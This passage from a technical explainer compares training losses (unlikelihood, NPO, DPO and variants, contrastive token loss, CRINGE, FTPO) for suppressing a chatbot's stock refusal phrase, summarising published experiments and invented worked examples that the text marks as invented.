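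With two authors to forget, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply, even when ordinary training on the remaining authors was added. With ten authors, only the NPO variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05. With 20, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent drove utility to zero in the ten-author test and left the model writing gibberish. Stopping early can help, but the best stopping point varied between tasks with no clear pattern.

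DPO failed in a different way. Zhang and colleagues used "I don't know" and similar sentences as the chosen answers, and the trained models tended to give the same reply to commonsense questions. A one-sided loss at least doesn't teach a new stock phrase in this way.

These results are strong evidence against plain gradient ascent, but weaker evidence on how NPO compares with unlikelihood, which wasn't tested. The task was also harsher than the shop's, since it involved penalising entire answers to remove facts.

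### From repetition to dialogue

The best early evidence for unlikelihood comes from work on reducing repetition. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles. Their token-level loss penalised every earlier word in the passage except the correct next one. For the sequence-level loss, the model continued a 50-word opening for 100 words, and the loss penalised any word in a repeated sequence. The table shows results when the model always chose its most likely next word.

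| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 26.72 |

The sequence-level loss had a larger effect than the token-level loss, needed only 1,500 further updates to the ordinary model, and slightly improved perplexity. This is good evidence for penalising what the model itself writes. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both losses to the ordinary one in 41 of 50 comparisons.

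A second test is closer to the shop's situation because it began with an existing model, GPT-2. Sequence-level unlikelihood cut repeated sequences from 50.6% to 4.2%. Perplexity also improved, from 20.75 to 18.49, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles brought it down to 15.82. Comparing the result only with the untouched model would have hidden the penalty's harm to perplexity.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the method to chatbots. They distinguished two kinds of repetition, copying from the conversation so far (context repeats) and repeating within a single reply (label repeats). On ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk between people with assigned personas, penalising both kinds of repetition reduced context repeats by 69%, from 0.113 to 0.035, and label repeats by 89%, from 0.021 to 0.0023,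 while perplexity hardly changed.

Penalising only one habit could make another worse. On Wizard of Wikipedia, where the chatbot discusses encyclopedia passages, a penalty on copying from the context cut such copying from 44.1% to 22.9% but raised repetition within replies from 1.4% to 3.7%. The shop should expect something similar if it suppresses only one of its refusal sentences.

They reported that the repetition penalty's weight controlled repeats smoothly and that only very high values raised perplexity. Their table of results at different weights is for another penalty, which targets words the chatbot uses more often than people do. "Frequent words" here are the most common words that together make up 40% of human usage, and F1 measures word overlap with the human reply.

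| Penalty weight | Frequent words | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 11.4 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 48.3% | 11.4 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 11.9 | 0.201 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 12.5 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 14.4 | 0.174 |

A weight of 1,000 is less extreme than it looks, because the loss first multiplies each word's penalty by p_model · log(p_model/p_human), which is usually tiny. For a word that makes up 2% of the model's output and 1.5% of human text, the factor is about 0.006, so the effective weight is about 6. Developers can't reuse a weight in another version of the loss without checking for such factors. The general pattern probably carries over, though. A weight of 10 corrected about a third of the excess with little harm to the model, while removing all of it raised perplexity by three points.

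### A blocklist in the loss

Of these experiments, the one closest to phrase suppression is the least encouraging. In *Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues at Microsoft trained BART to turn bullet points into paragraphs. They had 45,000 training examples and a list of unwanted phrases. Their "block loss" is sequence-level unlikelihood. The model writes a paragraph, and the loss penalises every token in a listed phrase of two to ten tokens. They used a penalty weight of 10 and a smaller dataset in which half of the examples contained listed phrases.

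The number of outputs with a listed phrase fell 29%, from 119 to 84. The paper doesn't give the size of the test subset, so these counts can't be converted to rates. The comparison also lacks a model trained with sequence-level unlikelihood but no blocklist, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the blocklist. The paper reports quality scores only for the models trained against repetition.

In one example from the paper, the bullet points said that abortion is illegal in Malta. The ordinary model wrote exactly that. The model trained with the block loss avoided the word and wrote instead that Maltese law forbids people to "carry out an unplanned pregnancy" unless the mother agrees. The detector would count this as a success, but the sentence is false and barely makes sense.

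The training data probably explains the small reduction. The human-written paragraph for the Malta example uses "abortion" twice. If the ordinary updates trained on such paragraphs unchanged, half of the training taught the words that the other half penalised. The bullet points also contained the word, so a faithful summary would likely repeat it. The shop can avoid this conflict by keeping the refusal out of its good answers to delivery questions. It can do little about prompts that call for the phrase except exclude them from the penalty.

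The block loss was also slow, taking 530 seconds per 100 training steps compared with 25 for ordinary training. Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues blame the search for matching sequences, which better code could speed up, but the model would still have to generate the text.

### Which tokens to penalise

Of the shop's 1,260 bad refusals, 900 went on to give the correct instructions. Applying NPO or gradient ascent to those entire replies would lower the probability of the instructions as well as the apology. The loss has to be confined to the phrase, and should usually cover only part of it.

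The trouble with penalising every token is that once a stock phrase has begun, the rest of it is nearly certain. Here are some invented but plausible probabilities for the shop's refusal, each given the tokens before it:

| Token | I | 'm | _sorry | , | _but | _I | _can | 't | _help | _with | _that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

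Unlikelihood pushes each token down by its probability, and these pushes add up to 9.3. The opening token, where the model could still have started a different sentence, gets about 7% of the total. The rest goes to words like "with", "that" and "but", which the model has to use in almost every reply. Because the model uses the same weights in every context, repeated pushes can make these words less likely elsewhere too.

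The push on "'t" is the largest and the most dangerous. If training makes "'t" less likely after "I can", some of its probability will go to "help", and the model will write "I'm sorry, but I can help with that", even when a customer has asked for someone else's home address.

Welleck and colleagues ran a test that shows the effect of penalising too much. Instead of repeated sequences, they penalised random words in the model's own text. Penalising 10% of the words lowered repetition from 42.9% to 25.3%. Penalising 90% left it at 43.4% and cut the number of different words the model used from 10,600 to 5,300. (With beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play, the 90% setting did reduce repetition, so the damage depends partly on how the model chooses its words.)

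There is also evidence that a model can tolerate a broad penalty. Li, Roller and colleagues penalised every token in sentences that contradicted something the speaker had said before, while continuing ordinary training on consistent ones. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. Sentences closer to the target were affected more. For one group that agreed with the speaker, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6. In the shop's case, the similar phrase at risk would be "I'm sorry to hear that", and a test on general conversation might miss the damage.

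On balance, it is better to penalise the token where the phrase first diverges from an acceptable reply, and to penalise later tokens only if the model keeps reaching them. Some newer losses also specify which tokens should replace the penalised one.

### Selecting tokens automatically

Two recent methods try to penalise only parts of a text, although both come from research on removing knowledge. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, divide each text into unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace, and general words. On TOFU, with ten authors to forget, ordinary NPO reduced the model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11. When they applied NPO only to the unwanted words, which ChatGPT had picked out, utility still fell by 74%.

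Careful marking alone does not seem to solve the problem, because the loss on the general words rose even though nothing in the training targeted them. Adding ordinary training on those words slowed the rise, which suggests that developers need to protect the words around a phrase as well as leave them out of the penalty.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced NPO. A loss on probability can fall because the unwanted token's logit goes down or because other logits go up, as in the worked case above where unrelated tokens rose. Their loss acts on the logit directly:

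L = −(2/β) · log σ(β · average(z_ref − z))

Here z is the unwanted token's logit in the model being trained, z_ref is its logit in the reference model, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The other logits don't appear in the formula, so the loss has no direct effect on them. In principle, training could reduce this loss by lowering every logit by the same amount, which would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The results suggest this wasn't a serious problem in practice. With 20 authors to forget, the full method kept about 70% of the model's utility and had the best forget quality of the methods compared.

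Results were mixed on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. The table shows results when each method also trained the model on text to retain. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model can reproduce the text it should forget, and retained knowledge is its score on questions about the text it should retain.

| Data | Method | Verbatim recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
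| News | Before unlearning | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| | NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | 29.4 | 43.7 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | NPO | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| | Zhou and colleagues | 0.3 | 40.2 |

The selective method was much better than NPO on the books. On the news articles, it preserved about as much knowledge as NPO but removed far less of the wording, and removing the wording is what matters for phrase suppression.

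Their automatic selector for MUSE would also be a poor choice for the shop. It hides one word at a time and uses a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict it. It labels the words DistilBERT predicts correctly as general and the rest as unwanted. This makes sense for private facts, which are hard to predict. But a stock phrase is easy to predict, so the selector would probably label most of the refusal as general and protect it.

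Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, don't select tokens in advance. Their loss gives each token a weight that depends on how confident the model currently is in it, and it needs no reference model. The weight on gradient ascent is

w = β · σ(β · log(p/(1 − p)))

With β = 1 this simplifies to w = p, and the loss has the same value as unlikelihood, −log(1 − p), averaged over the tokens. The gradient is different because training treats the 1 − p in the formula as a constant. For the token's logit, it is p(1 − p) instead of unlikelihood's p.

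This small change could be useful for the shop. The push is largest at a probability of 0.5, where the model is undecided, and almost disappears when the next token is certain. In the invented refusal above, the push on "'t" drops from 0.99 to 0.01, and the opening token's share of the total rises from 7% to 19%. But a phrase with a near-certain opening also gets very little push, so a model that nearly always starts with the apology would be slow to change.

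Yang and colleagues report that their method balances removing knowledge and keeping general ability better than earlier methods, on MUSE and on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. In their Harry Potter example, the probability of "magical" drops more sharply than under NPO, which spreads its reductions over the whole text. Stock phrases would be a harder test because they consist almost entirely of ordinary words.

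## Preferring one whole response to another

A pairwise loss is meant to make the replacement more likely and the unwanted phrase less likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard choice, but its loss can fall even when both the preferred and the rejected response become less likely. The probability they lose then goes to other responses that nobody marked as preferred.

### The DPO loss

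DPO measures how far each response has moved since training began. A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. A log-ratio of 0 means no change, and −2 means that the response has become about 7.4 times less likely. The margin m is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is

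L = −log σ(βm)

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a positive setting, often 0.1. Before training the margin is 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693.

The derivative of −log σ(u) is −(1 − σ(u)). Here u is βm, so the chain rule adds a factor of β. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing. Each training step therefore changes the model's weights in proportion to

β · (1 − σ(βm)) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

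where g⁺ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g⁻ is the gradient of the rejected one's. In other words, DPO takes an ordinary supervised step on the chosen response and a gradient-ascent step on the rejected response, and gives both the same weight.

The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect. In the reinforcement-learning objective behind DPO, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Its effect on the weight depends on the margin:

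| Margin | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.062 | 0.462 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

A larger β gives a stronger push at first but a weaker one later. At a margin of 20, training with β = 0.5 has practically stopped, while training with β = 0.1 still has about a quarter of its initial strength. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the same weight and describes the late weakening as how β keeps the model near its reference.

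### Only the difference counts

The loss depends on the two log-ratios only through their difference. With β = 0.1, very different outcomes can have the same loss:

| Outcome | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +4 | −4 | 8 | 0.371 |
| Both fall | −2 | −10 | 8 | 0.371 |

In the last row, the rejected response has become about 22,000 times less likely, but the chosen response has also become 7.4 times less likely. A developer who watches only the loss would see the same improvement as in the row above.

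The gradients show how this can happen. A small step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻. The dot product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much the two gradients overlap. It is large when a change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely. Two responses to the same prompt often share vocabulary, grammar and content, so a large overlap is common.

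If |g⁺|² is 4, |g⁻|² is 16 and the overlap is 6, the chosen response changes by 4 − 6 = −2 and the rejected one by 6 − 16 = −10, as in the last row of the table. The margin improves by |g⁺ − g⁻|², which is never negative. Training takes many small steps and the gradients change between them, but the same comparison applies at each step.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the preference loss improves. The paper calls this benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. For the shop, displacement would be benign if the probability went to another friendly opening, but not if it went to "Unfortunately, I'm unable to assist".

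Their simplest experiment used one-token replies. Each prompt gave a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing. They first gave the model one pass of supervised training on answers to 1,000 such prompts. They then ran DPO on a single prompt for 100 steps with β = 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table gives some of the average results, measured as the largest fall between any two steps of a run.

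| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | " No", but also "Yes" |

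These results rule out some simple explanations, such as conflicts between training examples or between tokens in a long reply. The most striking result, a shift to the opposite meaning, was less consistent than the fall in the chosen token's probability. In the OLMo runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by the fifth step, but by the 25th most of the probability had moved to " no" with a leading space. When Razin and colleagues left out the supervised training, the opposite answer gained notable probability only in Gemma-2B. The chosen token's probability fell in every combination they reported, although some of the falls were small.

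A model computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden representation of the text so far and a vector belonging to that token. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors have in common.

In an invented example, each vector has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for plainness. The direction of movement is "No" minus "Never", or (1, 2).

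| Token | Vector | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| Never | (−3, −1) | −3 − 2 = −5 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = +4 |

"No" now ranks above "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained the most. Training also changes the token vectors, which favours the chosen token, so displacement occurs only when the change in the hidden representation outweighs that effect.

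### Finding the pairs that cause it

For longer responses, the hidden representations at every position matter as well. Razin and colleagues combine them in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S⁺ is the sum of the hidden representations across the chosen response and S⁻ is the sum across the rejected one,

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − |S⁺|²

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. The formula has the same form as the gradient comparison with its sign reversed, so a high score predicts a fall in the chosen response's probability. The score is approximate because it gives every pair of positions the same positive coefficient, whereas about 69% of the true coefficients were positive in the models tested.

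They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by how much the likelihood of their chosen responses fell. In the lowest-scoring groups, that likelihood rose. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so the shop shouldn't assume that a pair is harmful just because its two responses differ by a few words. Computing the scores takes one pass through the data and no training.

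Training on other pairs can also lower the probability of a chosen response. Razin and colleagues show this for single-token responses, where the effect is strongest if a response is chosen for one prompt and rejected for another with a similar hidden representation. The shop could easily create this conflict by rejecting "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" when customers ask how to change their own address and choosing it when they ask for someone else's address. The two groups of pairs would then work against each other, and the effect would be stronger the more similar the hidden representations of the two questions are.

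### Training to refuse, with fewer refusals as the result

The same paper tests DPO on refusals. Razin and colleagues took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse, and sampled two replies to each from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred to other replies and used a reward model to settle ties. The training set had about 370 prompts, and nothing in it rewarded helpfulness. They trained the model on it for one pass.

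Even so, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the smaller Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

The models already refused most of the prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals. On those pairs, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, and it lowered the overall probability of refusing. Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. The learning rate may have made the drop larger, since Razin and colleagues chose the largest rate that kept training stable, 50 times the one in their single-token experiment.

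Rewording refusals could cause the same trouble, because the chosen and rejected responses are then both refusals. The shop's edited delivery replies also form pairs of this kind, since both versions give the instructions.

Razin and colleagues compared two main remedies:

- Filtering: they kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, using a version of CHES that corrects for length. This prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting point.
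- A supervised term: they kept every pair and added cross-entropy on the chosen response. This also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Five percent of this training set is only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate, as using the full set had. Most of the pairs were therefore harmful or useless for this purpose, and a few clear ones were enough.

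Filtering suits a developer who wants more refusals, because it tends to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. It suits the shop less well, because a pair that changes only the apology is likely to have a high score, so the filter would discard many of the examples that teach the new wording. For these pairs, keeping the data and adding a supervised term looks like the better starting point, even though filtering performed better in the comparison.

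### The squeezing effect

Penalising a response that was already unlikely can also concentrate probability on the model's most likely output. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, which Ren and Danica Sutherland had described in a 2024 paper.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. One unit gradient-ascent step against C adds each output's probability to its logit and subtracts 1 from C's, so the logits change by +0.70, +0.29 and −0.99. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by e raised to its logit change, then divided by the sum of these products, 1.80. The table also shows the result of a step against A and of a paired step that prefers B to C.

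| Output | Before | Step against C | Step against A | Prefer B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.783 | 0.566 | 0.469 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.215 | 0.423 | 0.528 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

The step against C also makes B less likely, although nothing in the example marks B as unwanted. A gains 0.083, only 0.008 of it from C and the rest from B. The step against A comes much closer to the intended effect, since most of the probability A loses goes to B.

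The source of the rejected text therefore matters. If the current model already gives a refusal almost no probability, training against that refusal mostly raises the probability of the model's most likely output. In the shop's model the most likely opening is "I'm", so penalising refusals from another source could make the stock apology more common. Unlikelihood largely avoids this problem because it penalises a token in proportion to the token's probability, whereas DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, however unlikely the rejected response is.

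Researchers disagree about whether squeezing explains likelihood displacement. In the table's last column, the paired step raises B and lowers A, so the squeezing is gone. Razin and colleagues prove that when the hidden representation is fixed and each response is one token, the chosen token's probability can't fall, because the step on that token always cancels the squeezing from the step against the rejected token. They conclude that an explanation has to include changes in the hidden representations.

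Ren accepts the cancellation but argues that it applies only at the first token where two responses differ. After that, the model conditions on different text in each response, so the two steps no longer match and squeezing can build up over a long reply. In a small simulation with a 16-token vocabulary, paired steps along random sequences made the probabilities more concentrated.

Experiments with real models support this. Ren trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses eventually became less likely, and the probability of even random word sequences fell quickly. The probability consistently rose for one kind of sequence, which Ren had built by taking the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. This is good evidence that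 DPO concentrates probability on outputs that were already the most likely, though it doesn't show how much of the fall in the chosen responses' probability comes from squeezing and how much from similar hidden representations.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPS* that squeezing also limits reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where the model samples several solutions and training penalises the wrong ones.

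### When the chosen response is much longer

Some of the shop's pairs contrast a bare refusal with a full set of instructions, so DPO can lower its loss through the difference in length.

If the refusal has 12 tokens and the full answer has 60, raising the log-probability of each answer token by 0.1 adds 6 to the margin, while lowering that of each refusal token by 0.1 adds only 1.2. Training can therefore reduce the loss faster by making long, instructive text more likely in general than by making the apology less likely.

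The token that marks the end of a reply can matter even more, because training formats usually count it as part of the reply. If training lowers that token's probability after the refusal from 0.9 to 0.01, the margin grows by 4.5, the same as if the apology had become 90 times less likely. The model could then still write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and carry on with the instructions. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment on refusals, but it is easy to check for by comparing reply lengths before and after training.

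Length also distorts the CHES score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the products between hidden representations of different responses were positive. If they all had the same value c, including those within a response, the score would be

c × chosen length × (rejected length − chosen length)

which is positive when the rejected response is longer and negative when it is shorter. Sorting by the raw score would put the shop's bare refusals among the safest pairs, simply because they are short. Razin and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their data and corrected for length before filtering.

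SimPO, a preference loss from 2024, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens and uses no reference model. In the example above, both changes of 0.1 per token would then count equally. Information about length remains, however, because the end marker still distinguishes the two responses. The marker also makes up a larger share of the rejected response's average because the refusal is short.

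Dividing by length also makes displacement easier in such pairs. The step becomes g⁺/60 − g⁻/12, so the chosen response's probability falls whenever the overlap exceeds 12/60, or 20%, of |g⁺|², compared with 100% under DPO. Razin and colleagues' analysis of weighted losses likewise implies that displacement is easier when the chosen response has a smaller weight than the rejected one.

Fixing the data first is safer. The shop can use each newly written answer as the chosen response and the same answer with the stock apology in front as the rejected one. The two are then similar in length, and most of the model's bad refusals already have the rejected response's form. Supervised training on the full answers can teach the model not to stop at the apology. Including some pairs where the chosen response is shorter would also help, so that length doesn't predict the preference.

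### Keeping the chosen response likely

Several losses help keep the chosen response likely. RPO adds the chosen response's cross-entropy to the DPO loss, and ORPO, the odds-ratio loss of Hong and colleagues, includes such a term. DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. In the earlier example, where the chosen log-ratio fell to −2, a penalty weight of 5 would reduce the margin from 8 to −2. The loss would then be 0.798, higher than before training.

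With a supervised term, the update includes an extra multiple of g⁺, which always raises the chosen response. Other methods weaken the step against the rejected response. The table applies both ideas to the invented gradients from before:

| Update | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| DPO plus half a supervised step | 0 | −7 | 7 |
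| DPO with the rejected step multiplied by 0.75 | −0.5 | −6 | 5.5 |
| DPO with the rejected step multiplied by 0.5 | +1 | −2 | 3 |

The supervised term gives the better tradeoff here, though other gradients would give different results. Its strength depends heavily on whether the code sums or averages the loss over tokens. Razin and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and 0.1 worked best for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the code sums over tokens, as in their analysis, a coefficient of 0.1 is twice DPO's initial weight of 0.05. If it averages over a 60-token response, the same coefficient is about 3% of DPO's initial weight.

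The refusal experiment is the most relevant evidence for adding a supervised term. The CLAIR results of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues add some support, though a loss that raises the probability of the chosen response clearly beat DPO on only one of two versions of their benchmark. Neither the supervised term nor such a loss protects replies to other kinds of prompt, which need supervised replay.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor below 1. They prove that, compared with DPO, one step changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to one minus the factor and to the overlap of the two responses' gradients. If the overlap is positive, the chosen response ends up more likely than under DPO, but the margin between the two responses is usually smaller.

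They checked the signs on UltraFeedback using a Llama 3-8B model after supervised training. The overlap was positive in 71.4% of pairs, and the effect on the margin was negative in 81.7%. They recommend a factor close to 1, either fixed or changing gradually during training, and report better results than DPO on a conversation benchmark and in direct comparisons of replies. The method won't help with pairs that contain no usable preference, such as one they cite from UltraFeedback in which the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female."

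A single factor treats all rejected responses alike, although the squeezing effect is worst for unlikely ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, therefore calculate a separate factor for each:

w = σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

Responses below the floor count as too unlikely to be useful, and τ controls how gradually the weight falls around it. With a floor of −3 and τ = 0.5, a rejected response with an average log-probability of −1 per token keeps 98% of its weight, while one averaging −5 keeps only 2%. A whole-response loss then pushes less against rejected responses as they become unlikely, much as unlikelihood loss does with tokens.

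The method was tested on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model that handles images and text, and the results were averaged over five runs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and MMMU is a set of college-level questions with images.

| Training | CIDEr on COCO captions | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% |
| Supervised | 136.5 | 71.8% |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% |
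| Zhang, Cai and colleagues | 142.6 | 74.6% |

The full method clearly outperforms DPO, but it also changes the supervised stage that comes first, so this comparison doesn't isolate the factor's effect. Zhang, Cai and colleagues say their other tests show that the factor is the main cause of the gains. Anyone who copies the supervised stage should check its extra term. The researchers describe the term as keeping rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, but their printed formula penalises those responses for being too likely.

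Ren's remedy is to train the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses before applying standard DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO begins. The figures below are the share of comparisons that the resulting model won against a model with ordinary supervised training, as judged by two language models.

| Passes of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
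| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra training made replies slightly worse at first but better after DPO, as the squeezing effect would predict. For phrase suppression, it would mean teaching the model the unwanted phrase before training it away, and the second stage might not fully undo the first. The shop doesn't need this extra training because it can collect rejected replies from its own model.

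A sensible first run for the shop would use those replies, pairs of similar length, and DPO with a supervised term on the chosen response. The shop should record the chosen and rejected log-ratios separately, and stop to investigate if the chosen one keeps falling. Even with these precautions, the loss acts on every token after the opening, although the edited pairs differ mainly in their openings.

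## Preferring other tokens at the point where the phrase begins

A pairwise loss can also compare single tokens. Developers take the text up to the point where the unwanted phrase would begin and train the model to score other tokens above the phrase's first token there. The loss ignores everything after that token, so the lengths of the two responses and their end markers don't affect it.

The comparison also affects fewer tokens directly. At a given position, the log of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum. A loss on that difference has a nonzero gradient for only those two logits, although training can still change the others because all the logits depend on shared weights.

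### Contrastive token learning

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, used this kind of loss to reduce repetition. Their contrastive token loss is

L = log(1 + Σ e^(z⁻ − z⁺))

where z⁺ is the logit of the correct next token and the sum runs over the logits z⁻ of the negative candidates. They add it to ordinary cross-entropy.

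The contrastive loss was designed to fix two faults of unlikelihood. Unlikelihood raises the scores of unrelated tokens, and penalizing one negative candidate can raise the score of another. The contrastive loss always pushes the correct token's score up and every negative candidate's score down.

With one negative candidate of probability q and a correct token of probability p, the push on each of their logits is q/(p + q). In the shop's model, where "I'm" has a probability of 0.644 and "You" has 0.237, the push is 0.73. One step of size 1 lowers "I'm" to 0.34 and raises "You" to 0.53. The logits of "To" and "Sure" do not change, but their probabilities rise slightly, from 0.087 to 0.095 and from 0.032 to 0.035, because "I'm" loses more probability than "You" gains.

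Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and treated the previous 60 tokens as negative candidates. These are the results when the model always chose its most likely next token:

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity, 512-token texts | Perplexity, 50-token texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9% | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.93 | 26.63 |
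| Token-level, then sequence-level unlikelihood | 14.4% | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| Contrastive | 0.8% | 18.72 | 64.01 |

The contrastive model repeated itself less than human writers, whose rate was 1.1%, but its perplexity on short texts more than doubled. Jiang and colleagues attribute the generally higher perplexity on short texts to a mismatch with the length of the training texts, and they cite sample outputs as evidence that quality didn't suffer. Crowdworkers preferred the contrastive model to the one trained with both forms of unlikelihood in 48% of comparisons and preferred the other in 43%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Those comparisons excluded highly repetitive texts. The contrastive loss therefore seems to be much better than unlikelihood at removing repetition and about as good otherwise.

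### Letting the model suggest the alternative

The contrastive loss needs a correct token for every negative candidate, which a developer who has bad replies but no rewrites of them can't supply. In *The Cringe Loss*, Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) sample the alternative from the model itself. For each token in a bad reply, they take the model's most likely other tokens at that position, draw one according to its probability, and apply log(1 + e^(z⁻ − z⁺)) to the bad token and the drawn one. They train on good replies with cross-entropy as usual. In the full method, a classifier then labels new replies from the trained model as good or bad, and they add those replies to the training data and train again.

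They tested the loss on a chatbot with 400 million parameters, first for toxic replies and then for replies that contradict the conversation. They measured F1, the word-overlap score used earlier, on ordinary small talk.

| Training | Safe replies | F1 | Replies without contradictions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
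| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

CRINGE's gain over unlikelihood is clear for toxic replies, modest for contradictions, and close to zero in a third test on general user feedback (an F1 of 17.8 against 17.5). There is reason for some caution about the 99.9% figure because the same classifier labelled the training data and judged the results, though a different toxicity detector also favoured CRINGE.

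Adolphs and colleagues print three of the CRINGE model's replies to offensive messages, and all three begin with "I'm sorry". One continues, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." Three examples are weak evidence, but the CRINGE loss, like unlikelihood, favours alternatives that are already likely, so it can replace one stock phrase with another.

Applying the loss to every token of a bad reply could also turn "can't help" into "can help", as described earlier, because the model's alternative to "'t" may well be "help".

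### How FTPO gets its pairs

Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) also compares logits, but only where the phrase starts. Its training data comes from the Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues. When a banned pattern appears, the sampler backtracks to the pattern's first token and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. It then applies min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the most likely one, and samples again.

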